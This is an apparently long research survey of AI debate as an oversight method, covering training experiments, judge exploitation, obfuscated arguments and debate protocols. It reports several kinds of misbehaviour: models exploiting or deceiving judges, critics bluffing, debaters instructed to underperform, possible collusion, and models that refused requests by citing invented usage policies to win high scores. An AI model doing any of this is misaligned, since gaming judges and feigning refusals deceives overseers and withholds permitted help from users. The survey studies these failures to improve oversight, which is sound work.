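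For each debate, the researchers asked the judge for eight independent verdicts. Each debater's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, so if six favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both could reason privately at length, but the researchers limited the critic's visible reply to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer replies. For comparison, they trained one model without a critic and another on the true answers.

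To decide which part of a debate deserved credit, the researchers picked one turn at random and kept everything before it fixed. The model then wrote several versions of that turn, each debate continued to a verdict, and training adjusted the model on that turn alone. About half of the training therefore improved the model's solutions, and half improved its critiques.

| What determined the reward | Training runs | Peak proposer accuracy |
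|---|---|---|
| Judge who read only the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge who also read a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The true answers give a rough ceiling for what a judge's verdicts could achieve. Kenton and colleagues express debate's benefit as the share of the gap to this ceiling that it closed:

share recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

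That percentage represents an improvement of only about two points, and it is sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from a single run. A ceiling one point higher would lower the share to 37%, and a ceiling one point lower would raise it to 57%.

Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak was truly higher at 99.87%. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also differed in word limits, and one used a different prompt. They report that these runs behaved alike, so combining them seems reasonable. But a two-point difference between one set of three runs and another of four is modest evidence.

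### Why stability matters more than the peak

The larger difference appeared after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, proposer accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the judge's rewards kept increasing. The Matthews correlation between verdicts and true answers declined steadily, a sign that the proposer was exploiting the judge. With a critic, the correlation took much longer to decline, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

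To stop the first kind of training at the right moment, a developer would need to know when accuracy had peaked. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to find the peaks. On a task without an answer key, the developer would see rewards rising and have good reason to continue, and might end with a worse model than an earlier version from the same run. When accuracy levels off instead of falling, the choice of stopping point hardly matters, so a method with a slightly lower peak could still be the better choice if its accuracy stayed there.

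In the transcripts, as training went on, the judge's assessments of a lone proposer's arguments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge had not been retrained, so the change must have come from what it was reading. The proposer had learned to win approval through presentation and confident language. Late in debate training, the proposer relied on these much less, though it still took mathematical shortcuts, and the judge still worked through the arguments step by step.

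Learning to exploit a judge's errors may also generalise more easily than mathematical skill. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, a model trained on the true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, but the rewards of a model trained on verdicts carried over much better. They attribute this to a judge's errors, which tend to be the same across questions, while a mathematical technique may help with only a few. If so, a few exploitable questions could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

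It isn't clear whether the critic helped by giving the judge information it could not have found alone or just by making the judge harder to exploit. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, which extends the 2018 pixel experiment, supports the second explanation, though in a much simpler setting. An agent picked an answer and showed four parts of an image to a fixed judge, either alone or with an opponent choosing half of the parts. As a lone agent searched harder for persuasive parts, the answers it picked became less accurate on all six sets of images, by 3.1% to 22.8%. With an opponent, accuracy stayed roughly level, but it was barely higher than when the judge averaged over randomly chosen parts.

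When the experimenters trained the judge to expect selected evidence, the lone agent did about as well as the debaters. An opponent might therefore be most useful when the judge can't learn how an agent behaves.

### Word limits

Kenton and colleagues and Wells and colleagues used similar rules, but exploitation by the critic was much worse in the Wells experiment.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
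|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder levels of MATH | Similar to a more difficult competition |
| Weaker judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Critic's private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | No comparable limit |
| Critic's visible reply | At most 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Verdicts during training | Increasingly rejected correct solutions | Stayed reliable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues see the difficulty of the problems as a key difference. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise correct solutions, and they think Wells and colleagues capped its reasoning to create room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues' own model still had a lot to learn about solving problems and criticising solutions. This difference in difficulty would plausibly affect exploitation, because a critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real mistakes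 to find and can raise its reward mainly by attacking good work.

The word limit may be just as important. In early runs without one, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. They also report that proposer accuracy collapsed. They conclude that debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrain them. So harder problems and more capable models were not enough to protect the judge. A limit of 768 tokens, which allows several hundred words, would have restrained the critic in the Wells experiment much less.

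A short word limit also prevents some useful criticism. A critic can point out an arithmetic slip in 100 words, but it may need far more to explain why an argument fails in one unusual case. The limits also did not make the critic honest. Late in training, it still quibbled over the wording of problems, and with a 150-word limit it became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate.

Kenton and colleagues can tolerate some of this because they discard the critic after training. They compare it to a "highly motivated defense attorney", who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie. On this view, a proposer that has to withstand unfair attacks will write exceptionally clear and well-supported solutions. But a critic that wins with empty arguments has less reason to look for real mistakes, so the judge may miss subtle ones.

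The researchers also tested whether a critic could learn to be useful if its reward did depend on the truth, using the answer key to train critics on solutions from a fixed proposer. One critic had to say whether a solution was correct, and it learned to do this fairly well. Another had to bring the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The model could evidently recognise good solutions, so the difficulty lay in persuading the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from or that the judge changed them too rarely.

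Kenton and colleagues' early trials also conflict with Arcadia Alignment's null result. In those trials, debates with an untrained critic worked no better than having no critic, and the researchers concluded that the two sides must train together. Arcadia Alignment found an untrained critic sufficient. The amount of pressure on the proposer could explain the difference. Picking the best of 20 solutions may not be enough to find an untrained critic's blind spots, whereas a proposer can learn them over a long training run. Neither result is strong enough to settle the question, because Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions and Kenton and colleagues describe their preliminary runs only briefly.

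### A weaker judge and a third turn

Letting the proposer rebut the critique did not help with the standard judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critique, the proposer exploited this weaker judge very quickly. Adding a critique slowed the exploitation, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With all three turns, the proposer's accuracy came close to its accuracy with the standard judge and only a proposal and critique.

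Elasky and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from rebuttals with finished models, but they had not trained any debaters. The new result suggests that a rebuttal can help when training has taught the critic to mislead and the judge can't check the critique without help. Kenton and colleagues' transcripts fit this explanation. With the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed and the judge was easily swayed. Once the proposer could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

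The researchers were less pleased with the replies, which escalated into accusations and emphatic language. They also noticed that the weakened judge's verdicts after three turns were less reliable throughout training than the standard judge's after two, but got worse at about the same rate. The final model may therefore depend more on how quickly a judge deteriorates than on how good it is at the start, although a poor judge slows learning.

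### Debaters told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also began some runs with a proposer prompted to give a wrong final answer. It followed the instruction at first, and accuracy started much lower. As training continued, it began to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary runs. This happened with and without a critic, but the verdicts again stayed more reliable with one.

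This probably happened because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. In another test with the weakened judge, the critic was also instructed to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Training did not correct the critic, and the judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debates, but the proposer still reached roughly the same peak.

Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a model can drop an instruction more easily than a habit from earlier training. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) used a set-up like that of Wells and colleagues and got a less reassuring result. Debaters told to underperform on one topic improved much more slowly on that topic than on others.

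All these runs also depended on the two sides competing. If the proposer and critic cooperated to deceive the judge, the verdicts would carry no useful information about the solution. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose starting debate training while models are still well behaved enough not to collude. They hope that rewarding each side for defeating the other will keep the models from learning to collude.

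## Arguments too long for the judge to check

Kenton and colleagues allowed their critic 150 words, which would be too few to examine a long piece of work. For long work, the debaters are meant to narrow their dispute to smaller and smaller parts of the claim until the judge can check what remains. Theorists have studied this narrowing in detail, but experimenters have hardly tried it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the opponent disputes only the step that calls a library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge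 can look up the version and decide without understanding the program.

### What perfect debaters could settle

In 2018 Irving and colleagues worked out which problems a judge could in principle settle with the help of debate. They treated the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If someone gives it a solution to check, it can handle the class NP. With two perfect debaters, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that each of these classes is larger than the one before.

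*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) outlines the proof, which works by repeatedly halving a computation. Suppose one debater, Alice, says that a computation of about a million steps ends in "yes". She states what the computer's memory would contain at the halfway point. If her answer is wrong, at least one half of the computation must contain an error. The other debater, Bob, picks a half with an error, and Alice states what the memory would contain at its midpoint. They repeat this until, after 20 rounds, a single step remains for the judge to check. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round.

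But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and for the longest computations no real machine could work that out. The proof therefore assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Nobody expected this of real AI systems, but researchers hoped that a capable model would have shortcuts for reaching the answer, and could use them to find the relevant part of an argument far too long for anyone to write out.

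### The human debates of 2020

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes an attempt to make debate work with people as both debaters and judges. The debates were about physics problems, such as how a ball on a string would move. Judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and also get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for them. A separate person answered questions about the meaning of each problem's wording, to keep the debaters from arguing about definitions.

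At first, dishonest debaters exploited the loose format by avoiding precise answers and steering attention away from the weak parts of their case. In response, the researchers made each debater state a set of claims, which the other could object to. They then chose one disputed claim for the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

Dishonest debaters also made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The experimenters addressed this with cross-examination. With an AI debater, they would save a copy when it made a statement, and the opponent could question that copy later. The copy would not know which part of the argument was now in dispute, so it could not adjust its answer to fit. The debaters in these experiments were people, who cannot be copied, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered instead.

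Barnes and Christiano could not fix the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater then defends that claim, and each new one, in the same way. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions for the wrong answer to follow.

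An example from formal logic shows how the flaw gets lost. Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement F, and nobody knows whether another statement, A, is true. The debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which without finding out whether A is true. The debater can then split each claim again with new uncertain statements. After seven rounds of splitting, there are 128 claims, and only one is false.

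Cross-examination catches debaters who change their story, so it doesn't help here, where the dishonest debater can commit to every detail and answer every question consistently. Commitment was supposed to give the honest debater fixed claims to attack, but that is useful only if the honest debater knows which ones to attack.

Honest arguments were also long, so judges can't just distrust every long argument. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments with around 30 steps written out in each, which was less than half of the total. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

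As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could answer any of the physics questions they studied with an argument too long for the judge to check. They gave examples but no figures for how often judges were fooled. They also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so some of the arguments may have been refutable even though these debaters failed to refute them.

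### One flaw in 100 steps

Imagine Alice argues in 100 steps that a bridge design is safe. Her argument depends on every step, and one is false. Bob knows from a simulation that the bridge would collapse, but neither debater can tell which step is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one step.

If the judge picks one of the 100 steps at random to check, she will miss the one flaw 99 times in 100. A sound argument of the same length would always pass, so passing is almost no evidence that the argument is sound. If she was 50% sure it was sound before the check, she should be about 50.3% sure after it passes. She would have to check 95 of the 100 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

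In training, Alice would win 99% of her debates with arguments like this and 100% with sound ones. If wrong answers gave her any other advantage, such a small penalty would hardly discourage her from giving them.

Random checks work much better when the conclusion can survive some mistakes in the argument. If at least 20 steps have to be wrong before the bridge is unsafe, ten random checks of an argument that an unsafe bridge is safe will find a mistake about nine times in ten. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments short enough or robust enough for random checking to work. They also thought that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither.

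### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) propose one way to settle a debate without the judge checking the whole argument. One debater, Alice, writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, reads all of it and names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They prove that the honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

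When people's opinions vary, Alice gives probabilities. In one example, she reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one because she estimates that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the experimenters ask human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

The number of raters needed depends on how much small changes in these opinions affect the final answer. It is constant only in the mathematical sense. Even in a favourable case, the published protocol's numbers would require millions of answers about the disputed step. A practical system could probably work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show how many.

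In the bridge example, Bob would read all 100 steps and predict what a careful person would decide about each, finding the flaw if his predictions are accurate. The method therefore avoids obfuscated arguments by assuming that the debaters can check every step and predict human judgments well. It also requires an argument short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation an AI can follow in a few steps may be too long for the AI to write out in a form humans can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left this case as an open problem.

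### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
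4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is small enough for the judge to check.

Alice earns points when Bob's estimates are inconsistent between rounds or the judge considers them wrong, but only if she predicted the direction of the error. The points available increase with each round, so a late success outweighs earlier losses.

If Bob could assess all 100 steps about the bridge at once, he would say that the bridge is unsafe and that each step has a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because he believes that exactly one step is false. Alice doesn't know which one it is, so she would almost certainly pick a true step. Bob's estimate for that step would be off by one percentage point, so she would earn almost nothing.

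But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Alice would again be able to show only a one-point error, even though he is completely wrong about the bridge. The protocol therefore guarantees that honesty pays for Alice only when her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the steps can't add up to a large error in the conclusion:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

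Here *ε* is the largest chance that any single step is wrong, and *ρ* measures how sensitive the argument is. The table compares the bridge with two examples from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In both examples, a claim counts as true if most published papers support it.

| Argument | What would overturn it | Sensitivity *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps that must all hold | One wrong step | 100 |
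| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | One wrong paper among the 50 | 50 |
| Two-thirds of papers support the claim | A quarter of the supporting papers being wrong | 4 |

Breaking the bridge argument into stages doesn't avoid the problem. If each claim depends on two smaller ones that must both hold, the sensitivity at each stage is only 2, but it compounds to 128 over seven stages. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows at the same rate.

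When Alice has no stable argument, the protocol errs towards rejecting her answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe choice, and suggest that it suits science based on many noisy studies better than mathematical proofs, which a computer could check separately. One of the researchers behind the 2020 debates replied online that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. The researcher argued that anyone could already be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty was doing this without also losing the honest arguments.

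The theorem guarantees that a suitable Bob exists who needs only moderately more computation than Alice, but the proof constructs him with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody can carry it out. Training would have to find him another way. The computation he needs also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so Alice can make only a few claims per round. The theory is still changing. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem.

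### How many judgments a debate needs

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much human judgment debate requires. *Debate is efficient with your time* measures the least that a judge has to read, which it calls debate query complexity. Alice writes down the result of every operation in a computation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's message, then the result of that operation and its two inputs. For a computation made of simple logical operations:

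bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of operations) + 3

For 100 operations, that comes to 10 bits, seven to identify the operation and three to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every problem that debate can settle efficiently needs only a number of bits logarithmic in the question's length, or around 20 for a question a million bits long. They assume that Bob has unlimited computing power and leave testing with real language models to future work.

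*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) drops the assumption of unlimited computing power and reaches a less encouraging conclusion. In its protocol, Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is more sensitive than the rules allow. Otherwise he picks a claim at random, favoring those that matter most to the conclusion. When two-thirds of papers supposedly support a false claim, checking one of those papers has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie, and repeating the check a few times makes exposure likely. Unlike the 2025 protocol's guarantee, this one holds for each question, not just on average.

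The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if the debaters can learn about human judgment only by asking for it or predicting it case by case. Bob and the judge together would need at least 80 human judgments, real or predicted, to be right at least 90% of the time about an argument like the one for the bridge.

The results are consistent because they count different things. The judge can decide with very little reading once somebody has found the flaw, but finding it can take nearly as much work as checking the whole argument. Debate only moves that work from the judge to Bob.

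### Concepts the judge does not understand

Narrowing also assumes that a long argument eventually breaks down into steps the judge can understand. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this is always practical. Experts can often be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. The experts' concepts make the reasoning short, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience that they can't set out as steps.

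In an online exchange about doubly-efficient debate, a critic illustrated the difficulty with the example of an inventor who shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You know perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss doesn't know the physics. The inventor plugs in a device, it works, and your boss is impressed.

A defender of debate replied that you could split your case into claims, for example that energy is conserved, that electricity is a form of energy and that the box has no infinite source of it. The inventor would have to dispute one of them, and the debate would continue on that claim alone. If the inventor disputed the conservation of energy, you could then make claims about how often physicists have tested it and what they found. The boss would end up ruling on something concrete, perhaps the result of one experiment, without needing to understand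 the whole argument.

The critic answered that nobody can derive a general law from a practical number of experiments without concepts such as entropy, which the boss also lacks. Without them, the boss would have to consider every possible kind of machine separately. The defender expected that judges could grasp the debaters' concepts given unlimited time and explanation. The defender also wanted to keep the gap in ability small by improving judges along with debaters. The critic thought such gaps already exist between people.

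The defender also conceded that dividing the case up this way would probably run into obfuscated arguments. This seems to be the more serious difficulty, because explaining an unfamiliar concept from the beginning makes an argument longer. Even if the boss can follow every step, there may be too many steps for you to find the one where the inventor went wrong.

### What experiments have tested

The experiments described so far mostly involve flaws that a debater can show by quoting a story, giving an input that makes a program fail or identifying a wrong step in a calculation. Nearly all the debates were also short. The finding that one critique often did as well as a full exchange is therefore weak evidence about long arguments, where the later turns are supposed to narrow the dispute.

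An argument is obfuscated only if the honest debater knows that its conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. Debaters in these experiments missed flaws, but that alone doesn't show that they knew the conclusions were wrong. An experimenter would need to test the two conditions separately, by asking the debater for the answer and then for the location of the error.

A proper test would also need sound arguments of the same length and style, since otherwise a judge could succeed by rejecting anything long. The judge should be able to check only a few steps, and the experimenters should vary the length, perhaps from 10 steps to 100, to see how quickly accuracy falls. The dishonest debater would need a strong incentive to hide its mistakes, which would probably have to come from training. One of the researchers behind the 2020 debates has argued that such tests should measure whether judges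 reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether debate beats some other method by a significant margin.

No experiment of this kind with language models seems to have been published. The physics debates remain the closest attempt. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes related work from the same year, in which Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. In an online discussion of prover-estimator debate, a researcher planning new human experiments said that later studies had been too small or otherwise too weak to detect the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute lists the absence of obfuscated arguments among the key assumptions in its outline of a safety case based on debate.

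Factoring could provide an easy first test. An experimenter multiplies two large primes and asks whether the result is prime. Both debaters can quickly establish that it isn't, but neither can find the factors. The dishonest one divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains none. The experimenter chose the primes, so she knows which claims are false and can withhold this as well as the answer. Barnes and Christiano used a similar example but doubted that it would cause trouble in practice. They thought a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, and distrust any argument that depends on finding them. The physics arguments had no such obvious warning sign, and writing hundreds of them with a known flaw in each would be much harder.

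## What the known answer does in these experiments, and what happens without it

In the factoring test, the experimenter would know both the answer and which claims were false, because she built the question herself. Experimenters use such knowledge to mark the judge's verdicts, but also to choose the question and set up the two sides before a debate, and to improve the judge and the rules between trials. A developer who used debate on questions that nobody can answer would have to do all of this some other way.

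### Choosing the questions

Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Jiang and colleagues kept cases in which exactly one of their two models was right, and Arcadia Alignment kept questions that its model had answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts. These filters make sense, because debate can't improve a model that always succeeds, and nobody can grade a verdict on a question with no clear answer. But the results apply only to filtered questions, while a developer's own questions would include unclear ones, and nobody would know which they were.

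A developer could look for disagreement instead. If two models give conflicting answers, or one model does so on repeated attempts, the developer can tell without an answer key that at least one answer is wrong. But this method misses questions on which every model makes the same mistake, and oversight may matter most on those questions.

### When neither debater is right

In most experiments with two options, the experimenters make sure that one is correct, and the judge can rely on this. For example, when Carro and colleagues (2026) assigned a belief to a model judge, they also told it that the debaters were arguing over which of two opposing statements was correct. A judge who knows that one option is right can reject an answer with a fatal flaw and accept the other without checking it.

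Nobody can guarantee this when the debaters choose the answers. In Ines's story, one debater might have said that her gauge had failed and the other that a rival company had bribed her. The judge might recognize that the bribery theory was false and pick the failed gauge as the winning answer.

Suppose a judge picks the right side in 80% of debates where one side is right. If neither side is right on 40% of questions, then:

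P(winner is right) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.48

The judge is as skilled as before, but the winning answer is now wrong more often than right. It is plausible that both debaters would be wrong on 40% of hard problems. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 61% of the puzzles. Two copies would both be wrong on 39% of the puzzles if they always failed on the same ones, and on about 15% if their failures were unrelated.

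| Questions on which neither side is right | How often the winner is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 15% | 68% |
| 40% | 48% |

One remedy is to let the judge reject both answers. If she did so on 70% of the questions where neither answer is right, and mistakenly on 10% of those where one is, she would accept an answer on 66 questions out of 100. About 43 of those answers, or 65%, would be right, compared with 48% when she has to choose one. But a developer without an answer key couldn't tell how often she rejects right answers.

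Another remedy is the proposer and critic format, which doesn't depend on anyone having the right answer because the judge can always reject the proposer's solution.

Debaters can also abandon the two options, as Mester found in *Arguing for the Truth?*, a small course project with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as debaters. In several debates about mathematics and physics, debaters gave up their assigned answers or proposed answers that weren't among the options. Some debaters defending a wrong answer admitted it was wrong and offered to work with their opponent. On a question about contract law, the judge gave a third answer that combined parts of both options. Mester could check such cases against the answer key, but a developer without one would know only that a model had changed its answer.

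### Making sure someone defends the right answer

When experimenters assign the sides, they use the answer key to ensure that one debater argues for the correct answer. If two copies of a model choose their own sides, they may both choose the same wrong answer, and the judge will never hear the case for the right one.

Rewarding a critic whenever the judge rejects a solution avoids this problem, because the critic only has to find a flaw and doesn't need to know the right answer. Kenton and colleagues used this approach in their training experiment. The critic will also attack correct solutions, so the approach relies more on the judge.

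The answer key may even have put debate at a disadvantage here. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. So when the critic exposed a real flaw, the judge might have had to solve the problem from scratch to reach the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is much harder than confirming one error and removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. On a task with no reference answer, a developer could reward sound reasoning directly, which might suit debate better.

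### Improving the judge and the rules

Experimenters often use known answers to improve their judges. Radhakrishnan trained the judge model on them, and the human judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment learned the right answer after every session. Elasky and colleagues needed the answer key to see that their original prompt was making one judge worse at judging consultancy.

Researchers can detect some judging faults without an answer key. If a judge changes its verdict when the debaters swap places, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Khan and colleagues also chose their human judges without a key, partly by how well the judges agreed with one another. These checks can identify erratic judges, but not those who are consistently wrong.

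Kenton and colleagues also used accuracy to choose between training methods. When they showed the judge two solutions side by side, the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster than with one. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly when they made the proposer set out its work in short numbered steps. A developer who saw only the judge's scores could easily have kept either method.

It is less clear whether the researchers needed the answer key to set limits on the critic's replies. Without it, they would still have noticed that the critic was winning almost every debate, and they could have shortened its replies until each side won about equally often. But evenly matched debates can still reward bad solutions, and the researchers needed the key to find out that the limits had kept accuracy from collapsing.

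Kenton and colleagues ran a test that could help a developer decide when to stop training. They matched the proposer from one point in training against critics from slightly earlier and later points, and counted each side's wins. The critic improved during roughly the first quarter of training, and the proposer until about 40% of the way through. After that, neither got consistently better at beating the other. The proposer's accuracy on new problems also levelled off about 40% of the way through training.

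This test uses only the judge's verdicts, so it would work on questions with no known answer. However, it shows only that the two sides have stopped getting better at winning, and debaters that had settled into misleading the judge would produce much the same result.

Reading the transcripts might reveal more. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, it began adding remarks written as if by the judge or the critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Anyone reading a few solutions would have seen that something was wrong. A more capable model might exploit the judge in ways that are harder to spot.

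### Testing whether the critic is better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues proposed the condition that the critic must be better than the judge. A developer would need labelled questions to test this condition before trusting debate on a new task.

Without labels, a developer can measure how often the critic and the judge disagree, but not which of them is right. If each marks solutions as correct or incorrect, then:

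critic's accuracy − judge's accuracy = *d* × (2*w* − 1)

Here *d* is the share of solutions on which the critic and the judge disagree, and *w* is the share of those disagreements in which the critic is right. If they disagree on 20 of 100 solutions, the critic could be anywhere from 20 percentage points more accurate than the judge to 20 points less accurate.

Under the formula, experts would need to check only the 20 disputed solutions, because the other 80 don't affect the difference. But the disputed solutions are likely to be among the hardest to check.

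### Later answers, agreement among experts and planted errors

Answers that become known later, such as the outcomes of forecasts and drug trials, are of little use for training a model now, but they could still show whether debate had worked.

Researchers would also need about 1,100 questions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. That may be feasible for forecasts but not for drug trials. And if a laboratory tests only the molecules the judge favored, it never learns which of the others would have worked, so it would have to test some of those at random.

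Experts can provide labels sooner. Many answer keys already depend on agreement between people, including the one for QuALITY, which the experimenters treat as the truth. Suppose three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When all three agree, they are right about 98% of the time:

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 ≈ 0.98

But the experts agree on only 52% of questions, and the test excludes the rest, which are probably harder. If the experts learned from the same textbooks, they may share the same mistakes. Debate is ultimately meant for questions beyond every expert, where their agreement would be much weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

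An experimenter can also create a known answer by adding an error to sound work and testing whether debate exposes it. This is possible even in fields with no answer keys, because the experimenter knows what she changed. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues reported in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (November 2026) that debate was little or no better than a lone judge at detecting faults planted in research code.

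Planted errors have two general weaknesses. The original work may already contain errors that nobody has noticed, and a critic who finds one will lose marks for it. Errors that a person or a model inserts on request may also be easier or harder to find than those a capable model would make by accident or try to hide.

### A stronger model as the standard

For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with smaller models and replacing the answer key with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. The stronger judge might detect whether the trained model was exploiting the smaller one.

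Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tried a similar arrangement without debate. They used gpt-oss-120b as the standard, having it score responses to general requests from 0 to 9, and trained smaller judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, to imitate its scores. They then trained three other small models to earn high scores from those judges, and used gpt-oss-120b to evaluate the results.

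Some of the small judges gave a score straight away. The models trained on these judges' verdicts earned higher and higher scores from them, while the same models' scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. A developer would hope to get this warning from a stronger judge.

Other small judges reasoned before giving a score. Models trained on their verdicts also earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b. When Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the models had learned to refuse the user's request by citing an invented usage policy tailored to it, and then to add an assessment that called the refusal appropriate. The researchers had already added a rule to gpt-oss-120b's instructions to guard against this kind of manipulation.

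The trick also worked on a judge from another developer. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, a trained model with only 8 billion parameters beat the benchmark's reference model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. That placed it above much stronger models, including Gemini 2.5.

The small judges that reasoned had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and Liu and colleagues found that learning from the reasoning was essential to the high scores. The small judges may also have picked up gpt-oss-120b's blind spots. A stronger judge that had not been used to train them would be a more independent standard, but the result with GPT-4.1 suggests that independence offers limited protection.

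A stronger judge is therefore more useful for detecting failure than for confirming success. If its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, something has probably gone wrong. If both rise, the model may have improved or may be fooling both judges. A debate opponent might have pointed out that the usage policy didn't exist, but nobody has tested it in this setting.

The experiment also shows that a good answer key may not be enough to choose a judge. On a fixed set of responses, the small judges that reasoned agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more often than those that didn't, but the two kinds had completely different effects in training. A developer also has to test how well a judge performs when a model is being trained to get high scores from it.

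### Debates on questions with no agreed answer

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) could not use an answer key for their debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions.

The researchers first asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for their views on each question five times, and counted each model's most common answer as its belief. Before a debate, they told a model about a judge whose character they had written to clash with that belief, then let the model choose a side. If the model put duty ahead of revenge, for instance, they might describe the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

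The models often switched to the side the judge would supposedly prefer. When they knew nothing about the judge, they rarely abandoned their own view. Facing an opponent didn't reliably reduce the switching. Claude and Gemini switched less often in debate than in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often. Using debate to train models on such questions might teach them to tell judges what they want to hear.

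The description of the judge was false. The real judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. Each of the four models defended both its own view and the opposite one before this judge, and all four were more persuasive when defending their own. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

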